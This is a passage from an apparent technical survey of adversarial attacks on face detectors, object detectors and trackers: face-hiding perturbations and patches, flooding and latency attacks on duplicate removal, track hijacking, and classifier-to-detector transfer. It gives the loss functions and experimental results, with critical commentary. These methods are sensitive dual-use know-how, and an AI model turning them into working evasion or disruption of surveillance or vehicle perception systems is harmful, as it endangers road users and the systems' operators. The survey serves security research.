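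Bose and Aarabi print the two scores in reverse order in both the equation and the algorithm. Minimising that version would penalise proposals for looking like background, which would help the detector. The line meant to keep pixel values between −1 and 1 also swaps the minimum and maximum, which would set every pixel to −1. These are presumably printing errors, since the reported attack works.

At each training step, the generator produces a perturbation, the detector scores the altered image, and the gradient of L_G flows back through the detector to the generator. Only the generator's weights change. Bose and Aarabi take several steps on one image before moving to the next, which they found necessary for small perturbations. The constant λ also needs tuning, since the generator hardly changed the image at 0.0001 and made easily visible changes at 10.

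They tested the attack on 600 images from the 300-W dataset, each cropped to one face.

| Score threshold | Faces found, clean | Faces found, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 599 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 597 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 595 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 593 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 563 | 0 |

Bose and Aarabi conclude that the attack is robust to the choice of threshold, but they did not test thresholds below 0.5. With two classes, the penalty reaches zero when the face probability falls to 0.5. They also ignored proposals below 0.7 during training, so the generator was not trained to push scores below that. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 might find many more of the faces.

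JPEG compression at quality 75, a typical setting, raised the share of detected faces from 0.5% to 5%, or from about 3 faces to 30. At very low quality, the detector found most faces again.

The generator's main advantage is speed. It produced perturbations for 1,000 images in 1.21 seconds, compared with 2.21 seconds for FGSM, because it needs no gradient once it is trained. The comparison leaves out training time, and Bose and Aarabi don't report how well FGSM hides faces. They also don't say which images they trained the generator on, which makes it harder to judge their claim that it works on new images.

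### When one face's perturbation spoils another's

Yang, Wiliem and colleagues (2017) found in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* that a picture with many faces is harder to attack than the cropped portraits in 300-W. They attacked HR, a single-stage detector that combines 25 detectors for different face sizes, using a loss that sums the errors over all boxes and all 25 sizes. They believed this was the first attack on a neural face detector.

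They pasted copies of a 30 by 30 pixel face in a grid on a blank image and attacked all the copies together. They tried two update rules, iterated FGSM and DeepFool. DeepFool moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient instead of using only the gradient's sign. The table shows the share of detected faces that each attack removed.

| Faces | Distance in pixels | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
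| 1 | – | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 40 | 34% | 67.5% |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5% | 99.7% |
| 81 | 40 | 18.3% | 11.0% |

Yang, Wiliem and colleagues explain the failures through receptive fields. The receptive field of an output is the set of input pixels that can affect it. Pixels in the middle have the most influence, and the influence falls off roughly like a two-dimensional Gaussian. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss for one output f is

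∇ₓL = (∂L/∂f) · (∂f/∂x)

The first factor is a single number, so the perturbation for that output has the same shape as its receptive field. It is strong on the face, with a weak tail that reaches the neighbouring faces.

The tails of neighbouring perturbations can add up. Suppose the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 20 pixels and the faces are 40 pixels apart. A face in the middle of the grid has four neighbours at 40 pixels and four at 57 pixels. At the centre of that face, the neighbours' tails together have 61% of the strength of the face's own perturbation. If the faces are 80 pixels apart, the figure is about 0.1%.

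This fits the DeepFool results, where doubling the distance nearly solved the problem. It fits iterated FGSM less well, since even a distance of 160 pixels raised its success only to 38.9%. The sign function is probably a reason, because it turns a weak tail into a full-sized step wherever no stronger gradient opposes it. The logistic loss may make this worse. Once a face's score is low, its own gradient almost vanishes, so its neighbours' tails determine how its pixels change and may make the face detectable again.

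The remedy is to confine each face's perturbation to its effective receptive field, defined as the central area with 90% of the influence. Let Cᵢ be a mask that is 1 inside this area for face i and 0 elsewhere, and let Lᵢ be the loss for that face alone. The direction of each update is then

sign( Σᵢ Cᵢ ⊙ ∇ₓLᵢ )

The masks are squares of 80 pixels for small faces and 140 for large ones. Computing every ∇ₓLᵢ separately takes one backward pass per face. A cheaper version computes the gradient for all the faces at once and then crops it, but each square then includes parts of the neighbouring faces' gradients. In the grid with 81 faces, this version removed 51% of the faces, while the separate version removed more than 90%. The 80-pixel squares still overlap at that grid's spacing, so the separate version evidently works despite some interference.

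On real photographs, Yang, Wiliem and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 20 out of 255 and 40 steps of iterated FGSM. The table gives the share of all labelled faces that HR still detected, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. FDDB and WIDER FACE are standard face detection benchmarks, and WIDER FACE sorts its faces by difficulty.

| Attack | FDDB | WIDER FACE, Easy | WIDER FACE, Hard |
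|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 92.4% | 77.3% |
| Whole image | 44.1% | 46.2% | 45.9% |
| All faces at once, then cropped | 4.8% | 30.1% | 29.3% |
| Each face separately, all boxes | 5.1% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Each face separately, top box only | 5.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% |

Cropping accounts for most of the improvement. Separate gradients make no difference on FDDB, which averages fewer than two faces per image, and help a little on WIDER FACE, which averages about twelve.

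The last row is consistent with the rule that an attacker has to suppress every box, because the attack reselects the highest-scoring box at each step. When one box's score falls, the attack moves on to the next, so it works directly on the maximum score.

Interference also affects general object detectors. On 300 COCO images, the whole-image attack on a Faster R-CNN's proposal network reduced average recall to 7.9%, and cropping reduced it further to 2.2%.

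The HR results assume an unusually powerful attacker. HR uses an image pyramid, and Yang, Wiliem and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each level. An attacker who can only supply the original image would need one perturbation that still works after all the resizing.

### One patch for every face

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, optimised a universal patch that hides faces. Their main target was a single-stage detector they call SLN, which has anchors of four sizes at every fourth pixel. They scaled the patch to half the face's width and height and placed it at the top of the face box, covering a quarter of it.

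The detector's weights stay fixed while gradient ascent on the WIDER FACE training images changes the patch p to maximise

L(p) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the face probability of candidate box i. Raising this loss lowers the scores. The four versions of the attack differ mainly in which N boxes enter the sum.

| Version | Boxes in the loss |
|---|---|
| Patch-IoU | IoU with the true face above 0.6 |
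| Patch-Score | Score above 0.5 |
| Patch-Score-Focal | Score above 0.5, each term weighted by Sᵢ² |
| Patch-Combination | Score above 0.5, and IoU above 0.3 with the true face or the patch |

Patch-IoU produced patches that looked like faces to people and that the detector classified as faces, even when the starting image was a lemon, a parachute or random noise. The patch covers a quarter of the face box, so a box drawn tightly around the patch has an IoU of only 0.25 with the face box. The Patch-IoU loss never includes such a box, so it doesn't penalize the patch for being detected as a face.

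That explains why the patch can look like a face, but not why it does. Yang, Wei and colleagues say only that this results from lowering the scores of most proposals. A more specific reason may be the detector's training, in which SLN learned to treat an anchor as background if its IoU with every true face was below 0.4. If the patch looks like a small face, the larger box around the real face resembles the badly fitting boxes that SLN learned to reject.

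Patch-Score includes the patch's boxes in the loss whenever they score above 0.5, which prevents the patch from becoming a detectable face. But it can also include high-scoring background boxes. The other two versions are meant to fix this. Patch-Score-Focal gives confident boxes more weight, and Patch-Combination includes only boxes near the face or the patch.

Selecting boxes by score also reduces the gradient wasted on boxes the attack has already suppressed. If a sigmoid or two-class softmax produces Sᵢ, the gradient with respect to a box's raw score is proportional to 1 − Sᵢ. A suppressed box at 0.1 therefore gets 90 times the gradient of a box at 0.99, which the attack still has to suppress. Leaving out boxes below 0.5 removes much of this waste. In the focal version, −S² log S is largest at S = 0.61, so if the gradient also flows through the weight, the attack pulls scores towards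 0.61 and no lower. This is low enough here because the detector reports a face only above 0.99.

The table shows results on the Easy faces of the WIDER FACE validation set. Yang, Wei and colleagues report precision and recall at that fixed threshold because they consider average precision misleading for this kind of attack.

| Pasted on each face | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0% | 73.4% |
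| Unoptimised noise | 99.1% | 54.9% |
| Patch-IoU, started from noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Patch-Score | 98.5% | 25.5% |
| Patch-Score-Focal | 98.4% | 23.1% |
| Patch-Combination | 98.2% | 20.6% |

Because the threshold is strict, SLN misses about a quarter of these faces even without an attack. Covering part of the face with noise lowers recall by another 18.5 points, to 54.9%, so only the further drop to 20.6% is due to Patch-Combination's optimised pattern.

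Patch-IoU hides more real faces than any other version, but about 97% of the boxes SLN then reports are false, and many of them mark the patches themselves. It is therefore of little use for concealing a person's presence, because the detector still reports a face in roughly the right place. Patch-Combination hides fewer faces but causes almost no false detections.

Yang, Wei and colleagues also pasted ordinary photographs of faces on to the real ones. The three photographs reduced recall to between 30.2% and 39.5%, while noise and pictures of objects left it between 51.8% and 55.2%. These results contradict their statement that recall did not drop significantly. A small face inside a larger one is apparently a problem for SLN even without optimisation, which supports the explanation above.

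The patches are less effective when smaller. Shrinking the Patch-Combination patch to 90% of its size raised recall from 20.6% to 35.4%, and shrinking it to 60% raised recall to 62.5%. Moving it to the middle of the face reduced recall to 14.8%, while recall was 39.0% with the patch at the bottom. There is no noise control for these positions, so part of the difference may come from covering the eyes and nose.

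Yang, Wei and colleagues also optimised Patch-IoU patches on other detectors and tested them on SLN, again on the Easy faces.

| Patch optimised on | Precision on SLN | Recall on SLN |
|---|---|---|
| SLN | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 32.9% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet (single-stage) | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| SSD | 42.5% | 29.9% |

The Faster R-CNN detector used SLN as its region proposal network, so the attacker had already optimised its patch against much of the target. The patches from SSD and RetinaNet are therefore a better test of transfer than the Faster R-CNN patch, which appears to transfer almost perfectly. They reduced recall far more than noise did, but hardly more than the most effective ordinary face photograph, which left recall at 30.2%. Patches may transfer between these detectors mostly because they resemble faces.

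Changing only SLN's backbone also weakened the attack. Patch-Combination, optimised on SLN with a ResNet-18 backbone, reduced recall from 81.9% to 47.6% when the backbone was ResNet-50 and from 83.6% to 56.0% when it was ResNet-101.

### Newer face detectors

Researchers have published few digital white-box attacks on newer face detectors such as RetinaFace and the face versions of YOLO, and there seem to be none on SCRFD, another widely used model. Other work concentrates on physical attacks. For example, Kaziakhmedov and colleagues used printed patterns against MTCNN, and *Got My "Invisibility" Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses patches against black-box systems.

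The main exception is FacePoison. In *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on five detectors, including RetinaFace and YOLO5Face. It is meant to protect people from face-swapping software, which relies on a face detector to collect and crop faces. Users would alter their photographs before uploading them, so that the software extracts the wrong regions.

FacePoison attacks the backbone's features instead of the box scores. Face detectors differ in how they turn features into boxes, but most of them share a few backbone designs, so the same loss works for all of them. The attacker first measures the cosine similarity between the last feature layer of the clean image, h_K, and that of the altered image, h′_K:

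s = (h_K · h′_K) / (‖h_K‖ ‖h′_K‖)

The gradient of s with respect to an earlier feature layer h′ᵢ gives a map Mᵢ = ∂s/∂h′ᵢ. It is positive where a stronger feature would make the final layer more like the clean one. The attacker then minimises

L = Σᵢ αᵢ (Mᵢ · h′ᵢ)

with a weight αᵢ for each layer. This weakens the features that preserve the original content and strengthens those that work against it. The loss contains no boxes, so the attacker doesn't have to decide which candidates to include. For video, Zhu and colleagues compute the perturbation on one frame and use optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves, to carry it over to the neighbouring frames.

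*FaceShield* has a similar purpose but targets MTCNN, so its perturbation has to keep working after MTCNN resizes the image to build an image pyramid. Image libraries such as OpenCV and Pillow resize in different ways, and a perturbation made for one method may fail with another. In tests with several resizing modes from both libraries, on 3,000 images from each of two face datasets, *FaceShield* worked with more modes than an earlier attack designed around bilinear resizing.

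## Attacks on duplicate removal, running time and tracking

Two steps of a typical pipeline have no trained weights. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes duplicate boxes by a fixed rule, and most trackers link boxes from frame to frame with a motion formula and a matching algorithm. An attacker can still manipulate both steps, because they act on the detector's boxes and scores, which depend on the pixels.

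### Shrinking boxes until NMS keeps them

*Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that makes the boxes too small to overlap, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps them and the output fills with false detections.

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels with centres 20 pixels apart horizontally have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.45 deletes the lower-scoring one. If both boxes shrink about their centres to 50 by 50 pixels, they share 30 × 50 = 1,500 pixels and cover 3,500. The IoU is now 0.43, and NMS keeps both. At 20 by 20 pixels they no longer overlap at all. For two squares of side s whose centres are a horizontal distance d apart, with d no larger than s,

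IoU = (s − d) / (s + d)

Daedalus minimises the average of the following loss over the candidate boxes of the attacked classes:

(cᵢ − 1)² + (wᵢhᵢ / WH)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence of box i, wᵢ and hᵢ are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. The first term pushes scores towards 1 so that the boxes pass the score threshold, and the second pushes the boxes' areas towards zero. Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the IoU of every pair of boxes directly, but YOLOv3's 10,647 boxes form up to 57 million pairs. That version took 2,376 seconds per image instead of 1,337 and failed more often at the stronger settings.

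On 100 COCO images, YOLOv3 returned 812 boxes without the attack and 286,469 with it, or about 2,865 per image. Shrinking two boxes with the same centre by the same factor doesn't change their IoU, so it can't separate them. YOLOv3 predicts three boxes in each of its 3,549 grid cells, and the centres of those three can nearly coincide. This may be one reason YOLOv3 didn't return more boxes under attack, though some boxes may also have stayed below the score threshold.

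Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, did not help in a test on one image, which is unsurprising if the boxes don't overlap. Wang and colleagues also tried discarding small boxes, but this hardly changed mAP or the share of false detections on ten images. That share can stay near 100% even if the filter removes most of the boxes, and they don't report how many remained.

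### Making the detector late

Adding boxes also slows NMS, since 20 times as many boxes can require about 400 times as many comparisons. This growth is quadratic, although *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) calls it factorial.

Their attack uses one universal perturbation for every frame, so the attacker has nothing to compute while the video is running. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

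- the average shortfall T − cᵢ, counting only boxes whose score cᵢ is below the score threshold T
- the average area of the boxes that pass the threshold
- the average of 1 − IoU between each original detection and its best match in the attacked image

The third term preserves the original detections, so that the attack takes longer to notice. Some NMS code compares boxes only within a class, so spreading phantom boxes over many classes would reduce the number of comparisons. Shapira and colleagues therefore assigned all the phantom boxes to the car class.

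On driving videos, YOLOv5s's processing time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 per second. NMS alone went from 3 to 40.5 milliseconds. However, this perturbation was made with no weight on the third term, and in tests on still images the detector found only 18% of the original objects. A weaker version preserved 77% of them, but about 9,000 boxes reached NMS instead of 19,200, and NMS took 13 milliseconds instead of 37.

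Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, concluded that shrinking the boxes is unnecessary. Common GPU implementations calculate the IoU of every pair before deleting anything. If n boxes enter NMS and m remain, the time is roughly

k(n² + mn)

for some constant k. Since m cannot exceed n, preventing every deletion at most doubles the time, while doubling n quadruples it if m grows in proportion. Overload therefore maximises only a sum of F(cᵢ), where F is an increasing function of the confidence.

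With F = tanh(c), a median of 19,677 boxes per attacked image reached NMS, compared with 10,955 with F = −log(1 − c). The slope of −log(1 − c) rises with the score, so much of the attack's effort goes to boxes that have already passed the threshold. TOG's fabrication attack also uses −log(1 − c), so a loss that produces confident false objects isn't necessarily the best one for producing many of them.

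Chen and colleagues ran the attack on a Jetson NX, a small computer for cameras and robots, and the median running time of YOLOv5s rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds. On a data-centre GPU, a stream of attacked images took 54 milliseconds per image instead of 16, so the threat depends heavily on the hardware.

They also tested whether m matters by changing the IoU limit. For YOLOv5s, the median time rose only from 200 to 245 milliseconds when the number of remaining boxes rose from 550 to 24,381. The smaller YOLOv5n fits the formula less well. Its median times at IoU limits of 0, 0.45, 0.8 and 1 were 52, 129, 61 and 139 milliseconds, although the number of boxes entering NMS varied much less.

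The obvious defence is to cap the number of boxes that enter NMS, which both papers discuss but neither tests. A cap bounds the running time, but if the phantoms outscore the real objects, it discards the real objects and the latency attack becomes a hiding attack. This should be less of a problem with Phantom Sponges, whose loss stops raising a box's score once it passes the threshold of 0.25. A cap that keeps the highest-scoring boxes would retain any real object the detector still scores highly. Overload keeps pushing scores up, so it is more likely to displace real objects.

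Neither latency attack transferred to other models. Shapira and colleagues' perturbation optimised on YOLOv5s didn't slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, and Chen and colleagues found no transfer even within the YOLOv5 family. When Shapira and colleagues optimised a perturbation on all three YOLO versions, it slowed all three. Another, optimised on only two versions, slowed YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s but had no effect on YOLOv3. The paper lists YOLOv3 as one of the two versions used for optimisation, which is probably a misprint for YOLOv5s. If so, this perturbation also failed to transfer to the version it wasn't optimised on.

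All these experiments used general object detectors. A face cascade such as MTCNN may be even more vulnerable, because it runs a second network on every window that passes the first. According to its designers' published timings, the second network takes about 1.5 milliseconds per window, so 1,000 phantom windows would add about 1.5 seconds, or less if the software processes them in batches.

### Pulling a track off its object

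A tracker stores a position and a velocity for each object. In each new frame, a Kalman filter predicts each object's box, and the tracker pairs the predicted boxes with the detected ones, usually by IoU. The filter then corrects its estimate by blending the prediction with the detection.

Detectors make occasional mistakes, so the tracker starts a track only after the detector finds an object in H frames in a row, and deletes the track only after R frames without a match. During those R frames, it moves the track at its last estimated velocity. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives recommended values of H = 6 and R = 60 for video at 30 frames per second.

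To erase a tracked car, a hiding attack must therefore succeed in 60 consecutive frames. If it has a 98% chance of succeeding in each frame, independent of the others, its chance of succeeding in all 60 is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

Jia and colleagues instead hide the real box and create a similar one slightly to the side. They choose the shift δ by solving

maximise M(box + δ, track), subject to M ≤ λ and IoU(box + δ, patch) ≥ γ

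where M is the cost of matching the shifted box to the existing track. The box moves as far as it can while the tracker still accepts it as the same object. The second condition keeps the box near the adversarial patch, where its appearance is easier to control. The attacker then optimises the patch with one loss term that removes the real box and another that creates the shifted one. Later frames need only the first term.

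In an invented example, a car's box is 100 pixels wide and the tracker accepts matches with an IoU of at least 0.3. A false box 50 pixels to the left has an IoU of 0.33, so the tracker accepts it. If the filter gave this detection full weight, it would estimate a speed of 50 pixels per frame and predict a position 100 pixels from the real car in the next frame. The real box would no longer overlap the prediction, and the tracker would treat the car as a new object. A real filter gives the detection only partial weight, so the attack often needs more than one frame.

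After the attack ends, the hijacked track can keep drifting for up to 60 frames (two seconds), and the real car has no track for the first six frames. A parked car can therefore seem to pull out into the road, or a car ahead can seem to move out of the way.

In 20 driving clips, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average and sometimes only one. With three frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object. These figures count frames in which the patch had already fooled the detector, so they don't reflect how hard that is to do on a real road.

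### Trackers that carry queries from frame to frame

Some newer trackers have no Kalman filter or separate matching step. Instead, a transformer represents each tracked object as a vector, called a track query, and passes it to the next frame along with fresh queries for detecting new objects. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu et al., April 2026) presents two attacks on these trackers under the name FADE.

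The flooding attack exploits the limit on the number of queries. It raises the scores of unused queries with the same squared term as Daedalus, and adds terms that make them resemble real objects and earlier tracks. If enough false queries survive, they crowd out the real ones. The memory attack minimises

a · cos(hₜ, hₜ₋₁) + b · ‖hₜ‖²

where hₜ is an object's vector in frame t, and a and b are weights. The first term makes the vector unlike its predecessor, so the tracker fails to recognise the object. The second shrinks the vector towards zero.

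Bouzidi and colleagues measure the damage mainly by higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA), which combines detection and identity. At a given IoU threshold,

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones. AssA measures how consistently the tracker gives each person the same identity over time. The final score is an average over several IoU thresholds. A tracker that detects everyone (DetA = 100) but often confuses their identities (AssA = 25) scores 50.

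The table shows HOTA on MOT20, a set of crowded pedestrian videos, when attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. "Hijacking" is the attack by Jia and colleagues.

| Tracker | Clean | Daedalus | Hijacking | FADE, flooding | FADE, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.06 | 42.07 | 43.62 | 42.63 | 40.38 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.56 | 29.25 | 58.27 | 29.64 | 56.68 |
| MeMOTR | 69.61 | 62.51 | 57.22 | 57.67 | 37.70 |
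| Samba | 62.49 | 59.86 | 54.70 | 46.85 | 54.91 |
| CO-MOT | 64.31 | 33.49 | 57.70 | 33.37 | 49.28 |

Bouzidi and colleagues argue that attacks designed for older trackers don't work well on these trackers. The table supports this for hijacking on MOTRv2, but not for Daedalus, which does as much damage as FADE's flooding attack on MOTR, MOTRv2 and CO-MOT. FADE is clearly stronger only on MeMOTR and Samba, the two trackers with more elaborate memory. Daedalus probably still works because raising the scores is enough to flood a tracker, whether or not the boxes overlap.

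To test transfer, they optimised the attacks on one tracker and applied them to the others, this time on the less crowded MOT17 videos and with three attacked frames. These are the HOTA scores for flooding:

| Optimised on | MOTR | MOTRv2 | MeMOTR | Samba | CO-MOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.63 | 59.96 | 67.35 | 62.91 | 58.16 |
| MOTR | 42.72 | 52.04 | 60.31 | 55.53 | 49.51 |
| MOTRv2 | 42.79 | 27.98 | 60.11 | 56.56 | 44.78 |
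| MeMOTR | 46.26 | 53.76 | 29.10 | 52.43 | 52.44 |
| Samba | 47.72 | 53.88 | 56.45 | 36.30 | 52.13 |
| CO-MOT | 42.74 | 49.62 | 60.32 | 56.29 | 27.03 |

Bouzidi and colleagues report strong transfer between related designs, such as MOTR and MOTRv2. But MOTR loses 11 to 16 points whichever tracker the attack comes from, so it may simply be fragile. MOTRv2 loses only 8 points to the attack from MOTR, a quarter of its loss under a direct attack. The best transfer to any of the other four trackers is from MOTRv2 to CO-MOT, with 43% of the direct damage. The comparison has no control with unoptimised noise, and such noise might account for some of the smaller losses.

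### Detectors without NMS

YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR are trained to make one prediction per object and have no NMS step for Phantom Sponges and Overload to slow down. DETR-style detectors use a matching algorithm whose running time can grow with the cube of the number of boxes, but it normally runs only in training. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a 2026 survey, therefore rejects the idea that an attacker could slow these detectors through matching.

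A tracker behind the detector still has to process every box. With T tracks and D detections, it makes T × D comparisons, and false detections that become tracks also increase T in later frames. An earlier attack, SlowTrack, exploited this in trackers behind detectors with NMS. According to *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), SlowTrack raised the crash rate of camera-based autonomous vehicles to 95%.

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) showed that removing NMS doesn't prevent this. Its universal perturbation maximises a smooth count of the boxes above the score threshold, plus a term that spreads the boxes over the image so they become separate tracks. The detector's own running time stayed within 1% of normal.

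At a limit of 8 out of 255, the slowdown was modest. With a common tracker called ByteTrack, the detector and tracker together took 1.47 times as long for YOLOv10, 1.18 times for YOLO26 and 1.09 times for RT-DETR, and never missed the 33-millisecond deadline for video at 30 frames per second. At 32 out of 255, YOLOv10 with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of deadlines. The slowdown was worst with another tracker, OC-SORT, which took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. Gu and colleagues also tested a cap on the number of boxes that enter the tracker, which restored most of the speed but discarded many detections on clean video.

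## Transfer from image classifiers to detectors

An attacker who lacks a detector's weights can still download a free image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many detectors reuse such a classifier as the backbone that computes their feature grid. If a perturbation made for a classifier also worked on a detector, the attacker could ignore candidate boxes and NMS. The first researchers to try this saw no effect, but later attacks removed most of a detector's mAP.

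### Stop signs that fooled only the classifier

In 2017, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues designed posters and stickers that made classifiers misread a stop sign, even in video filmed from a moving car. They cropped each image to the sign, resized it to 32 by 32 pixels and passed it to a road sign classifier. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos without cropping them.

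YOLO and Faster R-CNN both found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Both did worse on signs that looked small, and YOLO lost these sooner than Faster R-CNN. Lu, Sibai and colleagues give no detection rates, because they considered the result too clear to need a significance test.

They put the failure down to four differences between the cropped test and a real detector:

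- A close crop hides changes in distance and angle. Once resized, a near sign and a far sign look almost the same to the classifier, so the stickers never had to work at different sizes.
- A detector has to find its own box, and its boxes are rarely exact. A box that is off by a fifth of its width still counts as correct, but on a 32-pixel crop that would move the stickers by about 6 pixels.
- The classifier's input has only 1,024 pixels, nearly all of them on the sign. A single cell of YOLO's 7 by 7 grid covers 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096, so the attacker probably has to change more of them.
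- YOLO also uses pixels outside the box, so it can take the sign's surroundings into account.

All four are plausible, but Lu, Sibai and colleagues didn't test them separately. They could, for example, have shifted the crops by a few pixels and returned them to the original classifier. The models also differed in other ways. One of the two classifiers had only three convolutional layers and 17 classes of American road signs, while the detectors were much larger networks trained on everyday objects. The stickers might have failed on any large network, even with a perfect crop.

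Lu, Sibai and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector. Other researchers soon made such patterns by optimising them directly on detectors.

### The same backbone, and still no visible effect

Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, used a surrogate much closer to the target. They computed perturbations on ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50, and tested them on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet detectors with ResNet-50 backbones. The attacks were FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model.

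They saw no difference in the detectors' output. Their evidence is an example picture before and after the attack, with no mAP or count of images, so it can't rule out a moderate effect.

Gurbaxani and Mishra blame cropping for the failure of attacks on image classifiers to transfer to detectors. In their example, ResNet-50 classified an adversarial picture of a dog as a tennis ball with 75.65% confidence. Removing one row of pixels cut the confidence to 50.25%, and removing two more lines brought back a dog label. Rotating the picture by one degree also undid the attack, but making it 50% brighter did not.

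Gurbaxani and Mishra's explanation doesn't quite fit the detectors, because Faster R-CNN crops its feature grid rather than the image, and RetinaNet crops nothing. Resizing is a more likely cause. Faster R-CNN usually enlarges an image until its shorter side is 600 or 800 pixels, and in their test, magnifying the picture was enough to restore a dog label.

A bigger problem with the experiment is that the dog picture also failed to fool VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, even without cropping or resizing between the two models. Since the attack didn't transfer to another classifier, its failure on a detector is weak evidence about detectors. The attack's strength is also unclear, because Gurbaxani and Mishra set ε to 0.3 without giving the scale. This could mean a change of less than one brightness level or of about 77 levels out of 255.

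### Flattening a classifier's features

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from an attack that ignores the classifier's answer. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, reasoned that a network can't recognise objects if its features have no contrast, just as people can't see objects in a picture without contrast. Their attacker solves

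minimise Std(Fₖ(x′)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where Fₖ(x′) is the feature map at layer k of the surrogate and Std is the standard deviation of its values. The optimisation works much as in PGD, but it needs no labels, classes or boxes.

Suppose a layer has three features with values (4, 1, 1), the "dog" score is the first feature, and the "cat" score is the second. The dog wins by 4 to 1. If the attack pulls all three features to their mean of 2, the scores are tied at 2. More generally, a small step of size α in the direction that reduces the standard deviation changes an output with weights w by

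Δy = −α · Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

where a is the vector of features. An output is usually high because its weights are large where the features are large, which makes the covariance positive, so the attack lowers it. The same reasoning applies to a detector's box scores. Outputs with a negative covariance rise, and in a detector these may include "background". This would fit the example pictures, where objects mostly vanish.

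The formula describes only the surrogate's features, so an experiment is needed to show whether the detector's features flatten too. Lu, Jia and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and attacked one layer in each, with ε = 16/255 and 100 steps. The table gives results on 5,000 ImageNet images, which lack a full set of labelled boxes. The detector's output on each clean image therefore serves as the ground truth, so mAP without an attack is 100.

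| Surrogate | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 17.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 21.1 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The two-stage detectors lost nearly all of their mAP, including Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. YOLOv3 lost the least, about four fifths. On 1,000 COCO images with real labels, the VGG-16 version of the attack left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 19.8% and Faster R-CNN with 2.5%. We can't calculate the exact drops because Lu, Jia and colleagues don't report the clean mAP for the same images. They also made the attacked images only 224 or 299 pixels wide, which probably hurts detection by itself.

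The attack also transferred to a commercial product, Google Cloud Vision's object detector. It cut the detector's mAP on 100 images from 100 to about 33, again measured against the detector's output on clean images.

Lu, Jia and colleagues argue that older attacks transfer less well because their losses depend on the classifier's labels. But the older attacks did well when the team ran them with the same limit and 100 steps. The table below shows their ImageNet results, averaged over the five detectors. MI-FGSM adds momentum to iterated FGSM, DIM also transforms the image at random during the attack, and TI-DIM also averages over shifted copies.

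| Attack on the classifier | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.9 | 12.9 | 18.9 | 13.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 6.4 | 11.3 | 16.8 | 11.5 |
| DIM | 6.8 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| TI-DIM | 7.5 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| Dispersion reduction | 5.5 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 7.4 |

Even plain PGD, which is designed only to make the classifier wrong, removed 87% of the detectors' mAP. Dispersion reduction is better, but it beats DIM and TI-DIM by only about 2 points. The dispersion reduction paper reports a lead of 3.8 points because it averages the older attacks' 100-step runs with weaker 20-step runs. Its introduction claims an mAP 52% lower than under the best older attack, but the averages in its tables are 34% lower on ImageNet and 23% lower on COCO and VOC.

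The experiments have no control with random noise at 16 out of 255. Controls in other experiments suggest that such noise would have little effect, but they used noise only about half as strong.

### Large changes that people hardly notice

Dispersion reduction limits how far each pixel can move. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, limit how different the image looks instead. They measure this with the features of a VGG network:

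D(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖ωₗ ⊙ (θₗ − θ′ₗ)‖²

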